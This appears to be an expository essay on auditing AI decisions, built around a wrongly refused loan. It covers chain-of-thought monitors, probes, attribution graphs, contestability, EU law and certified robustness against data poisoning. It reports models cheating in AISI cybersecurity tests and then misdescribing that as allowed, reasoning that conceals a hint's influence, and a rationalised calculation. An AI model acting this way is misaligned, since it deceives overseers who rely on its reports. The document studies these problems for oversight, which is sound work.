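*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to score a piece of reasoning on *legibility*, whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage*, whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The leading models of the time scored well on difficult problems. The stated reasoning for the woman's refusal would also score well, since anyone can get from a ratio of 40% to a refusal. But a rationalisation can be just as legible and complete, so a high score on an easy decision is weak evidence of what caused it.

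OpenAI uses a more demanding test, in which a monitor answers a question about what the model did and a grader who knows the right answer checks it. The question might be whether an added hint influenced the result, or which theorem a proof relied on. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% gets 0.72, and one that flags everything gets zero.

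OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did substantially worse on this measure than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and the gap mostly closed where its reasoning was as long as Sol's. It remained in a medical test that measures the influence of a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for them. Astra's final answers in the same test cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, the reverse of what Young's last column would suggest. An auditor therefore has reason to ask for both the reasoning and the final answers.

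Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggesting that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. If this growth continues, the argument from necessity will apply to fewer tasks.

Some people have blamed the model's design. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", which sends data through the same layers repeatedly and so leaves some of the reasoning unwritten. The evidence for this explanation is mixed at best. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) studied small public models of this type in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They found that more repetitions lowered monitorability on some tasks under stress tests, but found no evidence that such models were systematically less monitorable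 than ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

The agent did not need its reasoning text to refuse the woman's loan, because any current model can divide 12,000 by 30,000 without writing it down. An agent working out which of forty banks to rescue, with thousands of linked debts between them, would be more likely to need its notes. An auditor who could follow those notes could learn more from them than from the notes on the loan.

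Following a model's stated reasoning takes skill. Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-14B to look for security flaws in short programs, then had a jury of three OpenAI models vote on whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the program, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Its verdict matched the human label in 42% of 59 cases, while always voting "correct" would have matched it in 53%. Across DeepSeek-14B and two other models, the jury rejected only 4 of the 34 analyses that people had judged incorrect.

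In one case the model claimed that a program set aside too little memory because its length count would stop early at a hidden end-of-text character. The jury accepted this unanimously, but the functions that copied the text stopped at the same character, so there was no overflow. Li and colleagues do not rule out that a better monitor would succeed, and an independent expert given the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels. Still, a coherent but wrong explanation persuaded this jury, and a lender that checks its agent's reasoning with another language model runs the same risk.

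### Asking the model directly

An auditor could ask the agent whether it used anything it shouldn't have, instead of reading its reasoning. AISI has asked a similar question of models that broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters while staying within a stated scope. A second model reviewed the records and flagged actions that were outside the scope or against the rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that ran the test.

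AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than 50% of the time. They often mentioned the action but said it was allowed.

AISI allows that some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules. In that case the model would not be lying, but its answer would be no more useful to an auditor, who needs to know whether the model cheated by the auditor's definition, not its own. Auditors would probably learn more by asking about specific events, such as "did you search the internet?", and comparing the reply with the log.

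The written reasoning was an unreliable substitute. It often did not mention the cheating, and one model, Claude Opus 4.7, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question because it adjusts how much it writes case by case. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

If the loan agent said that it had considered the woman's postcode, the lender would have good reason to investigate, but the lender would learn almost nothing from a denial. Even an admission wouldn't prove that the postcode was used, because the model generates its reply after the decision, and the reply may be only a guess about its earlier behaviour.

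### Probes

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from Astra that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Some of these require *white-box* access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token the model reads or writes. Activations determine what the model does next, so they contain the information it actually uses, but they are hard to interpret because nobody has labelled them.

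A *probe* is a small program trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build one for the loan agent, a tester would collect the activations from a few thousand applications, mark which applicants lived in poor districts, and fit a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the formula correctly predicts which new applicants live in poor districts, that information is present in the activations. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the model seems to represent the property along that direction.

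Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its decision. A model given an address, for example, will probably represent something about the neighbourhood, but its decision may not depend on it. Li and colleagues met a related problem in their study of security flaws. Their probes could detect from DeepSeek-14B's activations whether its reasoning contained steps such as identifying a flaw, with scores between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the model was rereading its own reasoning at the time, and a program given only the text did about as well, so the probes might have been detecting little more than the words themselves.

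To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the model's activations. Li and colleagues replaced the activations along the probe's direction with their average value, which removed that information and left the rest in place, and then had the model write a new analysis. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Because disturbing a model anywhere can change its answers, they repeated the procedure with five random directions, each of which changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The difference is barely large enough to look like more than chance, but it is some evidence that the model used what the probe had found.

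If removing the "poor district" direction changed the woman's result from refusal to approval, and removing random directions did not, the lender would have evidence that the model used her postcode. If she were still refused, that would be weaker evidence that the model hadn't used it, because the model might also represent the district in a way that the probe missed. A probe can also test only for factors that its designer thought of.

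### Following one attribution graph

*Sparse features* reduce the need to guess in advance which concepts to look for. A single number in the activations usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so it can't be interpreted by itself. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. The features are "sparse" because only a few are active at once. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. One feature might respond to references to Texas, however they are worded, and another to words that come just before the name of a capital city.

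An *attribution graph* shows how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin" without writing any reasoning.

In the graph, the word "Dallas" in the prompt activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. Both groups feed into features that favour the word "Austin", and these raise its probability until the model picks it. The model therefore worked out the state as an intermediate step that doesn't appear in its text. The graph also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to have combined a two-step inference with a simple association.

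So far this is a hypothesis, because the graph comes from the second network. Lindsey and colleagues tested it in the model itself by switching off the Texas features and switching on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. If the Texas features represented the state, the model should now name California's capital. It answered "Sacramento," as predicted.

Another of their graphs revealed a rationalisation. The model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user said that he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph showed, as the text alone could not, that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to a value that would give 4 when multiplied by 5.

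The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they estimated that their account captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graph includes whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce as an unexplained error. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words at each point, which can be the most important part of the explanation. The prompts were also short, whereas the loan agent reads a form, payslips and three months of bank statements.

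A graph of the model's decision to refuse the woman's application might show debt features feeding into "refuse", and lowering those features might produce an approval. That would be better evidence that the model used her debt than anything it wrote. But it would not rule out other factors, since her postcode could have contributed through the part of the computation that the graph left out.

### A behaviour with no visible mechanism

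More recent work shows how easily the search can find nothing. In a second study, Li and colleagues used the professor hint on DeepSeek-14B. The model correctly chose pilgrimages when asked what Pope Urban II's words about Jerusalem illustrated. It switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured that option, but not when the prompt presented it as the user's own belief. On 48 of 398 questions, the model switched from the correct answer to the professor's.

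Li and colleagues then tried to find the place in the model where the hint took effect, by *activation patching*. They ran the model on a question with and without the hint, copied some activations from the run without the hint into the other, and measured how far this restored the right answer:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the hinted one. If m is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, R is 3/6, so the patch has undone half of the hint's effect. A site that carried the hint's influence should have a high R on questions where the model switched answers and a lower R on comparable questions where it didn't.

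Seven such tests found no site that passed. An initial scan picked out promising sites, but they failed when the researchers retested them. The influence may be spread across the whole model, or these methods may be too weak to find it. A monitor that read the reasoning and the answer correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced sample, though a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done the same. People can therefore detect a behaviour without knowing how the model produces it. The reasoning text mentioned the professor in 73% of the cases the researchers examined, but without a mechanism to compare it with, they could not tell whether those mentions described what had happened inside the model.

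### What the lender could claim

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning should list the links the claim depends on and label each one as supported by tests, tested but not supported, or assumed. A claim is *licensed* if tests support every link, and not licensed if there is any link that tests failed to support. If some links are assumed and tests support the rest, the claim is *conditionally licensed*, and its author should say how to test the assumptions.

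In its letter, the lender claims that the woman's debts led to the refusal. This claim assumes that the reasoning text reflects the model's internal activity and that the text influenced the decision. The lender has tested neither assumption, so the claim is at best justified only if both are true. It could test the second by changing a figure in the reasoning and checking whether the decision changes. Testing the first would require access to the model's internals, which the owner of a closed model may not give. The lender could rerun the application with no debt without relying on either assumption, but that wouldn't show how the debt affected the decision.

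In a stronger letter, the lender would add that no other factor played a part. This claim also depends on the link from internal activity to text, but the lender can't name a test that would settle it. Hints and probes cover only the factors somebody thought to look for, a denial in the model's output is unreliable, and the best attribution graphs leave most of the computation unexplained. The lender could still list the factors it had tested, such as postcode, age and surname, and report how changing each one affected the decision.

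## Why a traceable decision may not be justified

Even if the lender can prove that its log is authentic, that the published model produced the refusal, and that the recorded debt led to it, the woman still owes nothing, so the lender has refused someone who meets its own policy. Its evidence covers what happened after the bureau sent the 12,000-euro figure, and the mistake happened earlier.

### Causes and reasons

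The cause of a decision is whatever produced it, while a reason for the decision is something that counts in its favour. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, makes this distinction between causal and normative explanations. If a model refuses a loan to a woman who has no debts, the causal explanation may be that it read a debt of 12,000 euros, compared it with an income of 30,000 and refused. A normative explanation would be that people with debts above a third of their income often fail to repay, and that she has such debts. The causal explanation is true, but the normative one fails because the debt does not exist. A decision can also have good reasons that did not produce it, as when a model refuses a heavily indebted man because of his postcode.

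The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* recounts an example from Boris Babic of the University of Toronto, in which a court clerk explains that a judge denied parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The clerk has only found something that fits the decision after the fact, and Babic makes the same criticism of programs like LIME. Even if the shirt had swayed the judge, it would not justify denying parole.

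### Three meanings of a correct decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define precisely what it means for such a decision to be wrong. They start from a fact that the decision maker would like to know but can't observe. For a lender, this is whether applicant i will repay. Let y be 1 if she will and 0 if she won't. If 1 also stands for approval and 0 for refusal, the *normatively correct* decision is

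d\*(i) = y

Nobody knows y on the day of the decision, so the lender has to rely on probabilities. Let x be the applicant's true details and p(x) the probability that someone with those details repays. The lender chooses a threshold τ, and the *epistemically correct* decision is

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

In practice the lender has only a model's estimate of the probability, p̂, and the details on file, x̃, which may be wrong. The *actual* decision is

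d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ reflects how much risk the lender accepts. Suppose the lender earns 1,000 euros when a customer repays and loses 4,000 when a customer defaults. It breaks even when 1,000 · p = 4,000 · (1 − p), so τ is 0.8. Suppose also that 93% of people with the woman's true details repay, but a scoring model using the bureau's report puts her probability of repaying at 62%.

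| Decision | What it depends on | Result for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether she would in fact repay | Unknown |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) = 0.93, above 0.8 | Approve |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) = 0.62, below 0.8 | Refuse |

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision *epistemically contestable* if d̂(x̃) differs from d(x), and *normatively contestable* if it differs from d\*(i). The refusal is epistemically contestable, but it may not be normatively contestable. If the applicant were about to lose her job and default, the lender would have reached the normatively correct decision by luck. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a lender committed to its own principles should reverse either kind of error given enough evidence. This matters because most such disputes end in negotiation rather than in court.

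Epistemic correctness comes closer to justification because it rules out decisions that are right by luck. But its definition takes the lender's aims and threshold as given. If nationality helped to predict repayment, refusing people because of their nationality could be epistemically correct and still be discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise this and leave such ethical objections to research on fairness.

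### Errors somewhere nearby

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would let people contest decisions. The idea is that an applicant compares the explanation with common sense and finds a conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues produced a striking one with records of 1,000 German credit applicants. They trained a decision tree of unlimited depth, which refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. The closest counterfactual was a loan of 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not turn a refusal into an approval, so the model clearly had a flaw. (It was right about 68% of the test cases, and approving everyone would have been right about 70%.)

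The flaw doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision but get different ones, one decision is wrong, and it could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows only that the model makes a wrong decision on this application or a similar one.

They support this with a small invented example. Each applicant has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it rises and then falls, although the true probability rises throughout. The applicants below are chosen to illustrate their argument.

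| x | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that 0.26 would have been enough. He rightly thinks that he and an applicant at 0.26 deserve the same treatment, but both should be refused.

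LIME gives even weaker evidence. For the applicant at 0.60, LIME's explanation is that a higher x lowers the estimate, the reverse of the truth. The model's probabilities are therefore wrong in that area, yet everyone within 0.1 of this applicant gets the correct decision. Anchors do about as well as counterfactuals. The model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, which conflicts with the sound rule that nobody below 0.5 should get a loan. This conflict reveals a mistake about an applicant at 0.49 but not about one at 0.55, who is correctly approved.

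All of this assumes that the applicant's common sense is right, but it is often wrong. For example, a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests, though. It concerns explanations combined with general rules of thumb, but applicants also know particular facts about themselves. Suppose the lender can give the woman either of two counterfactuals, both true of the model. If it tells her that it would have approved her with debts of 10,000 euros, she will realise that its records are wrong, because she has no debts. If it tells her that an income of 36,000 euros would have been enough, she may conclude that she earns too little. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar case, a mortgage applicant whose bank has the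 wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. They point out that the bank could catch every such error by showing applicants their records and asking whether the records are correct.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The woman needs the simplest kind, proof that the lender used a wrong value. If the model decides correctly whenever it receives true details, and her true details would have led to an approval, then the refusal was epistemically incorrect. The lender can hardly dispute the first condition, because it relies on the same model for its other customers. To show the second, she needs to know which details the lender used, prove the right ones, and have someone rerun the model. A letter from her old creditor would be enough proof, and neither she nor the lender has to understand how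 the model works.

A decision can also be wrong because the lender never asked about something important. Suppose an applicant has signed a contract for a job that pays twice as much, but the form has no field for future income. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts *overruling evidence* if taking them into account would change the epistemically correct decision. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and she produces her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. In these cases, no model exists that includes the extra fact, so the burden shifts to the applicant to persuade a person that it matters enough to change the decision.

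To show that decision makers should listen, they offer a theorem that an ideal predictor using more information makes no more wrong decisions on average than one using less. For a plain count of wrong decisions, this holds in general only when τ is 0.5. Suppose the lender with a threshold of 0.8 has 200 applicants who each seem 85% likely to repay. It approves them all, and 30 default. If it had known that half were 95% likely to repay and half only 75%, it would have refused the second half. It would then have made 80 wrong decisions instead of 30, approving 5 people who default and refusing 75 who would have repaid. Its profit would still have risen from 50,000 to 75,000 euros, because a default costs it much more than a missed loan. More information therefore improves decisions by the lender's own measure, but it can increase the number of people the lender wrongly refuses.

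The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Training a model involves many arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and different choices give models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, and for one applicant 70 of them refuse and 30 approve. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong. If approval is correct, 70 are. Either way, a model picked at random from the set has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about him. In general:

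P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{ P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0) }

Freiesleben and colleagues say this kind of evidence can be enough to reverse a decision, which seems too strong. The 30% applies to a model picked at random, not to this particular refusal. If the refusal is correct, the lender's model was one of the 70 that got it right, and there is no error to reverse. The split does show that the outcome depended partly on arbitrary choices, which is a good reason for a person to review the case.

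Agreement between the models would not prove much either. The theorem assumes that the details on file are correct, and all 100 models might well reject the woman because of the same false debt. A lender could also get agreement by choosing models that support its decision, so Freiesleben and colleagues want it to draw the models at random, without looking at the applicant's details.

### Reliability without explanation

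Few applicants could use a hundred models, and many would be content to know that the system is usually right. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend a similar view of computer simulations. A simulation runs through far more steps than anyone could check, so if scientists had to check every step before they were justified in believing a result, they could justifiably believe almost nothing they compute. Durán and Formanek adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, which isn't the case when a bad machine makes a good cup by luck.

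In their version, *computational reliabilism*, someone who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified in believing it. They do ask for reasons to think that the simulation is reliable, and these can come from four sources:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly implements its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
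- *Robustness analysis*, which looks for results that many different models share.
- The record of earlier successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

Each source must be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of support ends.

Babic points out that patients already take prescription drugs on this basis, without knowing how the drugs work, because regulators have required proper testing. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the theory to medical AI. They argued that a result's reliability gives a doctor grounds to believe it but is not enough to justify acting on it.

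Reliability describes how a process performs over many cases, so it may not justify a single decision. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue and rates a vegan named Yaojun as high-risk. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, so the model has learned a sensible pattern. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is 95% accurate, he has good reason to think his prediction is among the 5% that are wrong.

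The lender is in a similar position. If the bureau's reports are nearly always right, the lender may be entitled to believe the one about the woman until she produces her creditor's letter. After that it isn't, however good the bureau's record is. The lender can judge from the system's reliability whether to use it at all, but not whether to stand by a decision once someone has given specific reasons to doubt it.

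### Where nobody can check the answer

To measure reliability, a lender has to compare its decisions with outcomes, but it sees outcomes only for the applicants it approves. Suppose it approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 760 of them repay. It never learns what the 200 it refused would have done. Its decisions were right 96% of the time if all 200 would have defaulted, and 76% of the time if all would have repaid. The lender could narrow this range by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, though that costs money.

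A government can't do the same with an AI system that advises it on which failing banks to rescue. It can't let some banks fail at random to measure the effect, and it never sees how the same crisis would have gone under a different decision. Crises are also too rare for the system to establish a track record.

Some decisions have no hidden fact to discover, such as how large a loss small depositors should bear to save taxpayers a billion euros. People can give better and worse reasons for an answer, but there is no y that would later prove any answer right. Without y, neither d\* nor p(x) has meaning. Institutions often replace the missing fact with something they can measure. Huang and Grote mention using health costs to stand for health needs. A model could predict costs very reliably and still be wrong about who needs care.

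Computational reliabilism is of little help here. Verification still works, because it compares a program with its own specification, but validation and a record of successes both require known outcomes. Robustness analysis doesn't need them, because it compares models with each other. Durán and Formanek argue that if sufficiently different models give the same result, the real world is very likely to behave that way too. Their example is a pair of simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one built from individual people and the other from a network of travel between regions. But models trained on the same past decisions, or to predict the same substitute for the truth, can agree because they share the same errors. The only remaining source is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak.

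Durán and Formanek might accept this objection. They wrote about simulations, whose results scientists can often check against the world, and they extend their theory to other uses of computers only if there are suitable methods for establishing reliability. Those methods mostly don't exist for bank rescues, so anyone who wants to know whether the advice is justified has to examine the reasons for it.

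### Pleading one's own case

Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to such reasons even where a system is reliable. People can't realistically avoid the decisions of banks, employers and public agencies, so they need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them and get mistakes corrected, which she calls *informed self-advocacy*. Planning requires causal explanations of what usually leads to a good outcome. Influencing the rules or correcting mistakes requires normative explanations, which state the rule and the main reasons for it.

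She gives the example of an algorithm that the Australian government used to look for overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned 26,000 dollars in half a year and nothing in the other half, when he claimed benefits. The algorithm would assign him 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which he had no income, and could then send him a bill for benefits he was entitled to. Anyone could reproduce the calculation. The error could be found from the general rule alone, without knowing what any official had been thinking or how the software had processed a particular file.

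Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations as well as evidence of a mistake, even though evidence is easier to provide. Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known that they had a case. The problem would have been much easier to see if an employer had been required to explain why the test mattered for the job.

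To keep the cost down, Vredenburgh asks only for a general description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it. That would be enough for the woman. If the lender told her it refuses anyone with unpaid debts above a third of their income, she would know something had gone wrong. It's harder to see how the proposal would work for a system with broad discretion. Vredenburgh suggests using a simpler program to recover approximate rules from a complex algorithm, but people need to know whether those rules describe the algorithm accurately, and they may not be able to check.

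Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. Huang and Grote report that other critics commonly object that algorithms would have to meet a higher standard than human officials do, and that most people lack the statistical knowledge to use the explanations they would receive. Some critics would prefer independent bodies to test AI systems for safety, as they do with drugs.

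Such testing would be valuable, but it would not have helped the woman. The lender's model made no mistake with the information it received, so it could pass any accuracy test that used correct records. She was best placed to notice the error, but she could do so only if someone told her what information the lender had about her. Her case is a stronger argument for a right to see the inputs than for a right to a full explanation.

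### What a counterfactual can start

Huang and Grote define *contestability* as giving a person information they can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. They distinguish a *triggering standard*, which requires enough evidence to start a review, from an *overturn standard*, which requires enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for grounds for reversal, and this explains much of why the two groups view counterfactuals differently. An error on a case similar to an applicant's can be a reason to review the applicant's case even if it is not enough to change the result.

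Huang and Grote's strongest example is discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave out. If a rejected job applicant learns that the employer would have interviewed him if he were white, with everything else the same, he has a powerful complaint even if the model is accurate.

That particular counterfactual is hard to get. There are usually many ways to turn a rejection into an acceptance, and the employer would rather mention a missing internship than the applicant's race. Checking one characteristic at a time isn't enough, because a model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept her if both were. With ten characteristics that the employer must not use, and one alternative for each, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

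Huang and Grote would therefore let applicants put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone could use enough answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. They accept that this makes counterfactuals require many more resources than their supporters had hoped. This approach also doesn't help a person who doesn't know what to ask.

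### What European law asks for

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22.

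A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information, and another court then asked what the company had to provide.

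The Court of Justice answered that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a way that lets her understand and challenge the decision. The word "actually" rules out an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that handing over a mathematical formula is not enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. The Swiss banking law centre CDBF explains that a company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

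*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

| Provision | What the person can demand | Description or challenge |
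|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | A description, which must be good enough to support a challenge |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to express their view, and a chance to contest the decision | A challenge, but with no list of grounds on which it succeeds |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | A description |

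Article 86 does not mention challenging the decision. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups that had campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must nevertheless enable people to challenge it. The law firm Steptoe also reads the article as requiring an explanation that people can use to exercise their rights. On a narrower reading, a lender could comply by writing that its AI system assessed the application and found recorded debts of 12,000 euros against an income of 30,000. That letter would be accurate even though the refusal was wrong, but it would at least tell the woman what to dispute.

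None of the three provisions requires the lender to prove that its decision was right. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR nevertheless gives people a right to all the evidence they recommend. Their case is strong for the details on file, since the GDPR also lets people see their personal data and demand the correction of errors. It is strong for overruling evidence too, because Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view, although the lender may remain unpersuaded. The ruling in CK's case lends some support to a right to test other inputs, but a company could satisfy it by reporting a few results that it chose itself. Their case is weakest for a right to see how other, equally good models would have decided. It rests largely on a recital, a part of the law's introduction that guides interpretation without creating duties, and a lender that had trained only one model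 would have nothing to disclose.

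## Mathematical guarantees against corrupted inputs and training data

The clerk at the bureau made an honest mistake, but somebody could also deliberately enter a false figure, or corrupt the training data so that the lender's model misinterprets true ones. A lender's claim that its model is "robust to corruption" is neither true nor false until the lender states what an attacker may change, by how much, and which output must stay the same. Security researchers call a description of what the attacker can do a *threat model*. A lending model's decision might stay the same when a dishonest employee adds a hundred invented loans to the training data, but change when an applicant adds one sentence to a form.

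A precise claim can sometimes be proved for every attack that the threat model allows, including attacks nobody has thought of. Testing can't do this. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attackers later broke most of the defences that researchers had only tested.

### Randomised smoothing

Suppose the lender uses an image classifier to judge whether a scanned payslip is genuine. An attacker can usually fool such a classifier by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Randomised smoothing* counters this by making many copies of the scan, adding random noise to every pixel, running the classifier on each copy, and returning the most common answer.

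The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the classifier answers "genuine" on noisy copies with probability at least p_A, and gives any other answer with probability at most p_B, the smoothed answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

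The proof is easiest to follow when the classifier has only two possible answers. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original scan, and 1% of the cloud falls where the classifier answers "forged". An attacker who alters the scan moves the whole cloud, and succeeds once half of it lies in the "forged" region. The lender doesn't know the shape of that region, so the proof assumes the worst case, which is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the cloud's movement. Only 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations to one side of its centre, so the boundary must be that far away. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the attacker has to move the centre by 2.33 × 0.5 to reach the boundary, which is 1.16 as before.

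Cohen and colleagues also prove that this radius is the largest that can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier. The software can't calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so it estimates p_A by sampling. If the classifier labels all 690 sampled noisy copies "genuine", the lender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99.

With a radius of 1.16, the certificate covers changes of about 30 brightness levels out of 255 to each of 100 pixels, or about 9 levels to each of 1,000 pixels. Turning a 3 into an 8 on the payslip might mean changing 100 pixels from white to black. That is a change of size 10, so the certificate covers tampering that nobody would notice but not an ordinary forgery like this one.

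In 2019 this was the only certified defence that worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of test photographs at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. Larger radii need more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 67% at the smaller radius to 44% at the larger one.

More recent work adapts the idea to text, where an attacker replaces words instead of dimming pixels. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies that a text classifier will keep its answer if an attacker changes up to a given number of tokens. Its definition compares the original and altered texts position by position, so it doesn't naturally cover an applicant who inserts an extra sentence. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers statistical certificates that a language model will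 fail on no more than a stated share of inputs, such as 10%, when those inputs vary without malice. This is useful against typing errors, but an attacker would search for the inputs on which the model fails.

### Partition aggregation

An attacker can change the training data without altering any application. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, published what they believed was the first certificate against general tampering with training data.

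Suppose the lender has records of a million past loans. It assigns each record to one of 1,000 shares by the record's hash, then trains a separate model on each share. The 1,000 models vote on every application. Adding or deleting one record changes only one share, so it can change at most one vote.

Say the vote on an application is 620 to refuse and 380 to approve. Every vote that the attacker switches reduces the lead of 240 by two. After 119 switches the result is 501 to 499, and after 120 it is a tie. The refusal therefore survives 120 added or deleted records if ties count as refusals, and 119 if they count as approvals. In general, the number is

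ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

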